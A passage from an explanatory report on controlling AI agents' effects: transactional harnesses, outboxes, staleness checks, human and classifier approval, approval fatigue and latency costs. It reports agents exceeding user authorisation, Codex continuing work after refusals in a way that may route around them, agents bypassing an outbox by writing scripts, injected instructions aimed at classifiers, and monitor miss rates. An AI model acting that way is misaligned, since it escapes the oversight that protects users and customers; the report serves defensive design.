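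The chain is also the same if the summary contains nothing secret. "The service failed at 10:05" comes from the same log, so Cordon would have to block it or ask somebody to approve it. The links can also be hard to establish when a model writes the text, because the harness cannot observe which results in the model's context influenced a sentence. If the harness assumes they all did, almost every message late in a long task becomes suspect. If it counts only results the model visibly reused, it misses some paraphrases.

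In the customer clean-up, a similar chain leads from wrongly merging two strangers' accounts to a mistaken refund and email. The record shows that the two charges came from different accounts, which the agent combined during this task. The company could have the harness send every such refund to a reviewer. The harness shouldn't reject them automatically, because a real customer with two accounts may well have paid once on each.

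### Testing Cordon on risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led an agent towards a harmful effect. They combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk: writing to a sensitive file, writing to one through an ordinary-looking command, sending out a secret, sending out something derived from a secret through a command, and deleting many files at once.

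An unprotected agent committed the harmful effect in all 45 workflows. The researchers' adaptations of existing defences stopped the effect beforehand in 14 workflows, detected it only afterwards in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it beforehand in all 45. In one workflow, the agent read a setup note and ran a helper command that added data to the remote login settings. The request named only the helper command, but Cordon ran it on the separate copy, found the settings change and blocked it.

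The perfect score partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They wrote the workflows, using task patterns from existing benchmarks, and the five kinds of risk match rules that Cordon enforces. For example, a fifth of the workflows involved mass deletion, and Cordon's policy limits how many files a task may delete. The researchers also wrote the adapted defences and tried each category on only five workflows, so the figure of 14 is not an estimate of how many a company would stop by combining several defences. The test is good evidence that checking a whole task can stop violations that are invisible in single calls, if someone has written a rule against them. It doesn't measure what share of the harm in ordinary use such rules would cover.

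All 45 workflows were risky, so they also don't measure the rate of false alarms. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it, which suggests that the rules seldom interfere with the agent's work.

Atomix, the other system that holds back effects, relies on the company to supply a check on what the actions mean. Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 transactions that were invalid because of what their actions meant. Atomix committed all 22 without such a check, and none after the researchers added one.

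General rules can also fit a task badly. Merging 1,200 pairs of accounts removes about 1,200 accounts, so a limit of 100 deletions would stop the clean-up even if every merge were right. Raising the limit to 1,200 would allow the task, but also any wrong deletions in it. A more useful rule would require every deletion to belong to a merge, and the surviving account to contain all of the deleted account's payments.

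### An outbox in everyday use

GitHub uses an outbox for agents that work on the software projects it hosts. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read a project but not change it. To post a comment or propose a code change, the agent sends a request to a program that only records the request. After the agent exits, GitHub checks that the project's owners allow that kind of action, that the agent has not made too many requests, and that the content contains no secrets or unwanted links.

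Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), if an agent may open three issues and asks for five, GitHub rejects all five instead of accepting the first three. The same rule would be sensible for the refunds. If the company expects 300 and the outbox contains 340, the agent has probably misunderstood something, and the first 300 may include some of the wrong ones. But GitHub's limits apply to each run separately, so if someone started the clean-up twice by mistake, each run could propose 300 refunds. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total across runs.

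### When several agents share the same records

Suppose one agent merges accounts while another issues refunds. A refund may pass every check and still be wrong a moment later, because the first agent is about to change the same account. Atomix therefore has rules for both whether and when a transaction may commit.

While an agent works, Atomix records every resource the agent reads or changes, and gives the transaction a number that fixes its place in the order of transactions. Once all the agent's calls have finished, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) seals the transaction. This closes the list of resources, and Atomix aborts the transaction if a later call would add to it. Otherwise, a transaction could gain resources after Atomix had approved it.

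The sealed transaction waits until no earlier conflicting work can arrive. For each resource *r*, Atomix keeps a number called the frontier. The orchestrator may raise frontier(*r*) to *e* only after every transaction numbered below *e* that touches *r* has finished. A transaction numbered *e* may commit only when frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource on its list. Atomix then checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If so, it aborts the transaction, and the agent retries with the new data.

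Suppose a merge of accounts A and B has number 7 and a refund on account A has number 8. The refund is ready first, but frontier(A) cannot reach 8 until the merge finishes. When the merge commits, account A changes, so Atomix aborts the refund and the agent recalculates it from the merged account. A refund on an unrelated account does not have to wait.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated shop where four agents worked on the same orders, some cancelling them and others changing the address. Without coordination, the agents produced about five contradictions per run, such as an order that was both cancelled and modified. Locking an order during each single call hardly helped, because another agent could still change the order after the first agent read it and before it wrote. With Atomix, the agents produced no contradictions in 100 runs.

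This depends on the orchestrator raising the frontier at the right time. When the researchers made it raise the frontier too early, transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials, and when it never raised the frontier, all 200 trials stalled. Atomix also records only work that passes through it. If an employee edits an account by another route, neither the frontier nor Atomix's version count changes, so the company still has to check the live database before committing.

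### Testing whether emails leak

Mohammadi and colleagues' test with 500 emails that should never have gone out also shows which failures each method can handle. Each of the five causes of failure occurred in 100 trials per method, and the figures for Atomix are for correctly labelled emails:

| Method | A tool failed | The agent dropped this plan | The data was out of date | A final check rejected the task | The task timed out | Total leaked |
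|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transaction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Compensation (a saga) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checkpoint and replay leaked when a tool failed or the task timed out, because it repeated calls that had already sent something. A separate set contained 500 emails that should have gone out, and every method delivered all of them.

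Each cause produced either no leaks or a leak in every trial, so the test shows how each mechanism works rather than how often it would fail in practice. The benefit is not unique to Atomix, since two other methods that held the emails back also leaked none. One of them gives every tool separate functions to try, confirm and cancel an action. That method leaked emails from plans the agent had dropped in another experiment, where the researchers had connected it only to the database. Somebody has to connect the email tool to the outbox, whichever system the company chooses.

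### How large a transaction should be

If each tool call is its own transaction, the check cannot enforce a rule about several calls together. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within the budget and succeeds, but together they cost €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a nonrefundable flight.

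If the whole task is one transaction, the check can use all the evidence, but nothing takes effect until the slowest part is finished. If the clean-up takes a week, a refund the agent works out on Monday morning will not reach the customer until the following Monday, and a fault in one merge could delay all 300. The records could also change during that week.

Proposals differ on how much of an agent's work to commit at once. Cordon treats the whole delegated task as one transaction, but starts a new one when the agent's authority changes. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the smallest unit of the agent's intent whose effects must settle together, which is usually one phase of the work. Sun and colleagues use a smaller unit in their data-analysis agent, which commits or retries after each cycle of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. On tasks with environmental data,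 the agent scored 90.0% with this design and 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in its files and memory. The comparison shows that later steps go worse when they build on failed ones. It provides little evidence about the best size, since Sun and colleagues did not vary the size and measured the quality of the answers, not harm.

Trofimov and Novikov call the minimal set of effects that must become final together a "commit sphere". In the clean-up, a sphere could cover the same steps as the saga for one customer, since different customers' refunds don't have to become final together.

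The rules about totals still cover all 300 customers, so the company can check all the refunds and emails together, then release them one customer at a time. Customers still have to wait for the check, but a failed refund no longer delays anybody else.

### Effects that go stale while they wait

The harness should not release an effect if the reasons for it no longer hold, but most changes to a customer's record have no bearing on a merge. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested three ways of telling the difference. They used 16 kinds of operation in a PostgreSQL database and made a change between the agent's decision and the write:

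- A check for any change in the whole system blocked all 1,600 actions that were still safe.
- A check on the version of the record blocked 80% of them.
- A check on the conditions that made the action safe blocked none.

The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes, because a version check blocks an action whenever its record has changed at all. All three checks stopped every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. But Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that the conditions did not cover, and the third check missed all five.

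For a merge, the conditions might be that both accounts still exist, that the names and dates of birth still match, and that neither account is under legal hold. A new phone number would then not stop the merge. But the company has to think of every condition that matters, whereas a version check also catches changes to the record that nobody anticipated. If holds are stored in a separate table, the harness also has to stop a lawyer from adding one between the check and the merge. The harness could accept a merge automatically when the only fields that changed are on a short list of harmless ones, such as the phone number, and send the merge back to the agent if anything else changed.

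When the harness does use versions, it should record them itself. Zheng and colleagues had three small models state which version of the record they had read. Relying on the models' answers allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while using the version recorded by the harness allowed none. One model, Phi-4-mini, misstated the version number it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals.

### Releasing several effects

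A database can commit 1,200 merges at once, but emails leave one by one. If the mail server fails after the 140th, 140 customers have an email and 160 do not. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no harness can prevent this by itself. If the failure persists, treating the task as complete leaves some required emails unsent, and abandoning it leaves 140 sent emails that nobody can recall. The classical solution requires every service to guarantee that it can do its part before any of them acts. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary mail servers and many other services cannot give this guarantee.

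Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and records what has gone out. Under GitHub's specification, the other operations continue when one fails, and the result is reported as a partial success. Stopping is safer when the effects depend on each other, but continuing makes more sense when notifying 300 separate customers, because a problem with one person's address shouldn't keep the others from getting the news.

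The sending program can also crash after sending a message but before recording that it did. When it restarts, it may send the message again. Richardson warns that whatever receives the messages must therefore recognise repeats, which is easy for a program but not for a customer reading email. Cordon resends an effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, so it takes the opposite risk, that a customer might receive nothing. The company can choose according to which mistake is worse. A second copy of an email is a small annoyance, so the harness can resend it, but it should not retry a refund without checking whether the first attempt succeeded.

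### When the agent needs an answer

An agent whose email is in the outbox receives only a notice that the email is queued, so it should not proceed as if the customer had read it. Under GitHub's specification, however, the recording program returns "success" before anything has happened. An agent could reasonably report that it has opened an issue, and the later check might then reject the request. "Recorded, awaiting approval" would be more accurate.

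A placeholder is enough for steps that only need to refer to an earlier one, as with the refund reference numbers. GitHub lets the agent give a new issue a temporary name and use it in later requests. It replaces the name with the real issue number when the requests are released.

A placeholder does not help if the agent needs the result to decide what to do next. SSW, a software company that uses GitHub's system, recommends in its guide *chain agentic workflows together* that such work be split into separate workflows, so that the first releases its effects before the second begins. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating for a user cannot learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer. Similarly, if the agent has to ask a customer which of two accounts to keep, the customer cannot answer while an outbox holds the question until the end of the task. The company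 running the agent can check and release the question as its own small transaction, then start another when the customer replies. Each early release is checked with less information, because the agent has not yet done the work that follows.

### Effects that bypass the outbox

An outbox can hold back only the effects that pass through it. An agent that can run commands on a machine with internet access can write a short script that sends an email without using the email tool. Cordon blocks network access for commands unless the tool declares a need for it, and either rejects unsupported tools or records them as violations. Recording a violation helps an investigator later but does not stop the email. GitHub's arrangement is stronger because the agent never has a credential that could change the project.

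Other programs can bypass the outbox too, such as one that emails customers whenever their accounts change. The company has to turn that program off during the clean-up or send its messages to the outbox.

Tools rarely come with the information that a harness needs to hold back their effects. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official Model Context Protocol registry. Only 12.9% had a usable label for whether their changes were destructive. The protocol's standard labels don't cover whether a tool can hold an action, report its outcome or cancel it, so the company's programmers would have to supply this information themselves. In Atomix, this took about 17 lines of code per tool. That is little work for five tools, but a mistake in those lines can cause an email to be sent before the task is checked.

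### The 300 refunds and 300 emails

In the clean-up, the agent can do all its work on a copy of the database and leave the refunds and emails in the outbox. Before anything commits, a program checks that there are exactly 300 refunds of $60, that no customer has two, and that none of the accounts is under legal hold. It also checks that each email is addressed to the customer getting the refund. Refunds that depend on charges from two different accounts go to a reviewer.

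If the set passes, the harness commits the merges and then processes the customers one at a time. For each customer, it rechecks the refund conditions and sends the request with an idempotency key. Once the payment company confirms the refund, the harness adds the reference number to the email and sends it. If the payment company rejects six refunds because the customers' cards have expired, the harness holds those six emails and returns the cases to the agent, while the other 294 customers get their refunds and emails. If the harness sent all the emails in one batch, those six customers would get emails about refunds they hadn't received.

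The rules will not catch a mistake that nobody anticipated, such as a sentence in every email that leads customers to think they owe $60. If the company releases ten refunds and emails first and waits a day for replies, the mistake would confuse ten customers instead of 300.

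## Human sign-off at the point of no return

A person who reads one of the 300 emails might notice a misleading sentence that the automatic checks missed. Human sign-off is often the last chance to stop an email or a payment, and it is common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask a person to approve actions while the agent works. How much protection sign-off gives depends on what the person sees and how many requests they have already answered.

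### What the reviewer needs to see

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes the command `make clean && make` to remove old build files and recompile a program. Each project has its own file defining what "clean" does, so the same command can delete only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but delete the source code and the project's history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen, so a sound sign-off process has to show the effects. This is fairly easy for refunds and emails in an outbox, since each entry already contains the recipient and the amount or text.

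The reviewer also needs to know how each effect could be undone. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed 115. They recommend that a request show whether and how the action can be rolled back. A reviewer who knows that the company can restore merged accounts from saved copies can spend more time on the emails.

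The original instruction should appear next to the effects, because an agent can have permission to do something nobody asked for. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found it had changed others too. The harness should quote the user's own words, because the agent may have lost part of the instruction when the harness compacted its session.

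An approval should be narrow, like those in Cordon, which cover one action, one destination and a limited time. Wang and colleagues warn that an "always allow" button silently widens what the agent may do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, gives the example of a customer-support agent that relies on permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over one of its components, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. An expiry time limits this risk, but the harness must still check whether the data has changed, as it must with a saved dry run.

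A refusal needs a clear scope. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the coding agent Codex stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest separate options for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach.

### A bad approval screen and a good one

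Suppose the merges are finished and the harness is ready to release the refunds and emails. A bad screen might look like this:

> The agent wants to run: `release_outbox --all`
>
> Reason: Completing the refund task as requested.
>
> Allow | Always allow | Deny

The reviewer cannot tell how many customers will get a refund or what the emails say. The reason comes from the agent, which would give the same one if it had made a mistake. "Always allow" would also cover the next outbox, whatever is in it. A better screen might contain the following:

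| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Refund 300 double charges of $60 each, email those 300 customers, and leave alone any account under legal hold." |
| Refunds | 300 refunds of $60, $18,000 in total, each to the card that was charged twice. Open the list. |
| Emails | 300 emails, one to each refunded customer. Read the full text, with the parts that vary marked. |
| Automatic checks | No customer has two refunds. No account was on the register of legal holds at 2:05 p.m. |
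| Needs your attention | 9 refunds depend on charges from two accounts that the agent merged during this task. Open all 9. |
| If something is wrong | Refund: ask for the money back or write off $60. Email: send a correction, but a disclosure is permanent. |
| This approval covers | Only the refunds and emails on this list, until 6 p.m. today. |
| Choices | Release the 291 without a warning. Release all 300. Reject this list. Reject it and rule out this approach. |

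The reviewer now has nine unusual cases and one email text to read, which might take ten minutes. The harness should build this screen from the outbox rather than from the agent's account of its work, because an agent that has confused two customers would describe the refund as a correction for one customer charged twice.

### How well people catch a dangerous action

The largest test of human approval comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who answered the agent's permission requests in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

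Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well at every stage of a session.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why the classifier would replace manual approval as the default. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects, who might well catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study.

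The testers had equally little to lose throughout, so low stakes do not explain the decline from 17% to 5%. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who clicked through requests fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The decline is still a reason not to ask about every effect in the clean-up. If the harness asked separately about each of the 300 refunds and 300 emails, the reviewer would have 550 requests left after the first 50.

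The testers would also have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. If the classifier and the testers had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%.

People did better in a smaller study with fewer and plainer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. Each request described the action in everyday language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested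 ones. Still, 12 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

The two studies tested different people and different risks, so the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% does not measure the benefit of plain language. Some of Yan's participants may also have welcomed the help. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is much less serious than deleting a database.

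### Approval fatigue in ordinary work

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's care as requests pile up. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but careful reviewers would do the same if 97% of the requests were fine. How often people avoid the requests is a better sign of fatigue. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

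Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same decline among programmers who review code written by agents. They studied 11,429 GitHub reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by agents. When they pooled the reviews and sorted them by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

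A simpler comparison of each reviewer's earlier and later reviews showed a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code needs fewer comments, and the agents' developers updated them during the study. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they could not rule out that better code justified the extra approvals. Reviewers also took longer to respond, with a median of 13.5 hours in later reviews compared with 3.9 hours in earlier ones.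 A growing backlog could explain the delay, but the data do not show how long anyone spent reading.

In Salerno and colleagues' study, one practitioner said that after many similar permission requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third admitted reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default.

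These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably overestimate their own care. They also suggest that people focus their attention somewhat sensibly. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and nearly two thirds said the same of unexpected requests. A harness can help by making such requests stand out, but this stops working if every request carries a warning.

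Salerno and colleagues also conclude that a harness that learns from past decisions should not treat forty clicks on "allow" as a wish to have the forty-first request approved automatically. The person clicking may have been tired or in a hurry.

### Approving plans and batches

Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The 39% suggests that users read the plans and are willing to disagree with them. It doesn't measure how often they catch dangers, because people can also reject a plan when they would prefer a different method.

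A plan also lets the reviewer correct a mistake before the agent repeats it. Suppose the agent proposes to treat two accounts as duplicates whenever the names match. A reviewer can require matching dates of birth as well, and may prevent dozens of wrong merges with one decision. Someone who reviewed the merges one at a time might take each matching name as evidence that the merge was correct.

However, nobody can approve the individual merges at this stage, because the agent has not yet searched the database. The approval should cover the method and allow the agent to work on the staging copy, but not to commit anything. The company needs a second sign-off on the actual list of effects, since an agent can make mistakes in carrying out a good plan.

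A batch approval, like the one on the better screen, replaces hundreds of requests with one, but a single careless click then releases 300 refunds and 300 emails. Batches work only if the harness highlights unusual cases and the reviewer can remove some items without rejecting the rest. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, where one early error can mean starting again. This preference doesn't show whether people catch more errors by confirming intermediate steps.

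Another way to cut the number of requests is to have people set rules in advance. Yan tested this with a second group, whose members chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than the people who were asked about every action. This was mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison was not fully random, but it is still a reason not to expect people to make better decisions just because they wrote the rules.

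### Showing effects instead of commands

Wu and colleagues measured how much it helps a reviewer to see effects. Their reviewer was a language model, so the experiment does not show how people would respond, but it does show how much information a command leaves out. Their system, Caper, works in four steps:

1. It saves the state of the agent's sandbox, which has no network access.
2. It runs the proposed command there, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
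3. It condenses the record into a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted, and gives this to the reviewing model along with the user's task.
4. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the reviewer saw the conversation and the command but no report of effects, it blocked 63 of the 102 safe commands, and 18 of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1 safe command, and 8 dangerous tasks ended in harm.

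When a model predicted the effects, only 4 dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the reviewer again blocked 63 of the safe twins because the predictions were inconclusive. A human reviewer who got that many false alarms would probably start ignoring them.

In one example, a user asked the agent to run a database migration, a change to the database's structure. The command also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command without having to read the program. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part it needed.

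Like other sandboxes, Caper cannot show what a payment company would do with a request. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and behave well until later, which Wu and colleagues did not test for. In the clean-up, a report like Caper's would suit the merges, while the outbox would supply the details of the refunds and emails.

### Automated reviewers

A model can also review actions in place of a person, as in Claude Code's auto mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan as of November 2026. In the original design, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review. A classifier model reviews everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

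The classifier works in two stages. A quick check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

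Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own explanations so the agent cannot use them to influence the classifier's decision. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because an attacker could hide instructions for the classifier in a web page or file.

This protection would also withhold information that matters in the clean-up. The classifier would receive the request to merge accounts 412 and 413 but not the two records, so it could not detect that they belong to different people or that one carries a note about a legal hold. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in its example, where the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up a computing job's number or made it up. The company would still need its ordinary program to compare each merge with the records.

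In figures from March 2026, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

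In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The same mistake could let an agent in the account clean-up delete accounts that merely looked abandoned, if the classifier read "merge the duplicates" as consent to do so.

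In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% on requests that deliberately left the target or scope unclear. They attributed this to the harder cases rather than an error in Anthropic's figures. Wu and colleagues designed 102 tasks around damage that auto mode cannot detect because it is hidden inside a tool. Under auto mode, 64 of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 7 when Caper took over the approvals within Claude Code. The difference was much smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, with harm in 14.8% under auto mode and 10.0% under Caper.

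Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether the destination of an upload is public. It also found that, among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. The classifier accounts for little of this result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation.

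Wang and colleagues argue that a model should assist people here but not replace them. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out things that only the user knows, and even a better model cannot recover them. They also note that none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to judge what the user wanted. The spread of auto mode has weakened this second argument, but not the first. Wang and colleagues propose that a model filter out the clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions and leave the rest to a person.

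Yan's third group tested roughly this arrangement. A model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants. Although they had fewer requests to answer, the participants blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who reviewed all 18 actions. So in the clean-up, it would be safer for the harness to reject any merge of a held account than to refer it to somebody who might click "allow".

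Anthropic describes auto mode as better for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. Even after making auto mode the default, the company advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Official guidance

Governments have started to recommend human sign-off for irreversible actions. On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published the joint guidance that contains the customer-support scenario (CISA, 2026). According to Doolpa's summary, *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026), the guidance recommends human approval for irreversible operations such as financial transactions and data deletion.

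The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of this advice rules out the whole clean-up, which involves $18,000 and the personal data of 40,000 people. A company that goes ahead anyway would at least have to have a person approve the refunds before they are issued.

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, is more permissive. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale, and recommends approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. One example is a payment above a set amount. If a company applied a $100 limit only to single payments, all 300 refunds could go through without review, so the limit should also apply to the total.

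IMDA also recommends regular audits of the reviewers, including how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times can reveal obvious neglect, such as a reviewer approving a list of 300 refunds in four seconds. The overruling rate is harder to interpret because it falls both when reviewers become careless and when the agent improves. A company could distinguish these causes by borrowing the method of Anthropic's study and occasionally adding a plainly wrong refund, which the harness will never pay, to see whether the reviewer removes it.

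## What the structure costs in speed and capability

Checking an agent's work before it commits takes computing time and makes the agent wait for people. The harness also sometimes blocks steps that a legitimate task needs, and programmers have to build the copies, outboxes and tool labels. The computing usually takes seconds or minutes, but a reviewer who is in a meeting can hold up the task for an hour.

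### Computing time

YoloFS slowed file operations very little, but a system that also tracks and checks every effect must do more work. Chen and colleagues timed Cordon on their 45 risky workflows. The table also gives the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which providers charge for.

| Condition | Mean time per task | Change in time | Tokens, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
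| No Cordon | 25.6 seconds | – | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.4 seconds | +22.7% | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.6 seconds | −7.5% | 1.42 million |
| Cordon, a mixture of both | 31.1 seconds | +21.8% | 1.45 million |

Cordon used 24 to 28% fewer tokens because it cut many of the risky runs short. Without it, the agent often went on to write more commands and reason about the results. Ordinary tasks contain no violation that would end the run early, so a company shouldn't expect these savings in everyday work.

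The share of running time that Cordon spent on its own checks and records is a better guide. It was 22 to 23%, excluding the wait for approval. An ordinary task with the same share would take about 30% longer than without Cordon, though this is a rough estimate from tasks lasting less than a minute. Cordon also copies the working folder before running a command, so the delay grows with the size of the project.

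Cordon did not measurably reduce the agent's success on small sets of harmless tasks. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent succeeded in 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference equivalent to one task in 40. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the agent scored 100% both ways, so those tasks may have been too easy to reveal a small loss. Chen and colleagues compared only success on these tasks, not time.

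### Waiting for approval

Approvals in Cordon's timing test took about 12 or 13 seconds each, judging by the difference between the times with and without the wait. A reviewer with other work to do will usually take much longer. Suppose an agent needs two hours of computing and stops for six approvals that take 40 minutes each. The task takes six hours, four of them spent waiting. Doubling the agent's speed would cut the total only to five hours, and no increase in speed could bring it below four.

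This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to AI-assisted work. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *N* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

When computing takes a third of a job's time and waiting for approval takes the rest, doubling the agent's speed makes the whole job 1.2 times as fast, and no increase in the agent's speed can make it more than 1.5 times as fast. As models get faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the total time, rising from 67% to 80% when the agent's speed doubles.

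The company can save more time by reducing how long the agent waits for approval. If reviewers answered in 20 minutes, the task would take four hours. If the agent did everything on a staging copy and asked for one approval at the end, the task would take two hours and 40 minutes, assuming the reviewer could still answer in 40 minutes with more to read.

Another option is to let the agent keep working while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes such a system, which saves the requested action and notifies the agent when the answer arrives. If the agent made a request every 20 minutes and never needed an answer to continue with the next piece of work, the six-approval task would also finish in two hours and 40 minutes. In many tasks, though, later work depends on earlier answers. An agent that calculates refunds from merges awaiting approval may have to recalculate them if the reviewer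 rejects a merge.

Real sessions contain a lot of idle time, though approvals account for only part of it. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,037 coding-agent sessions from a single day. In the median session, the model and its tools were running only 20% of the time. Most pauses lasted one to ten minutes, and their causes included waiting for approvals, for new instructions from the user and for other agents.

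*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,265 sessions by 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex. Waiting for the user's next message took up 92.3% of session time. Some people left sessions open overnight, but the share was still 64.3% with each pause capped at an hour. The median pause was 1.4 minutes, and a tenth of pauses lasted more than about 20 minutes.

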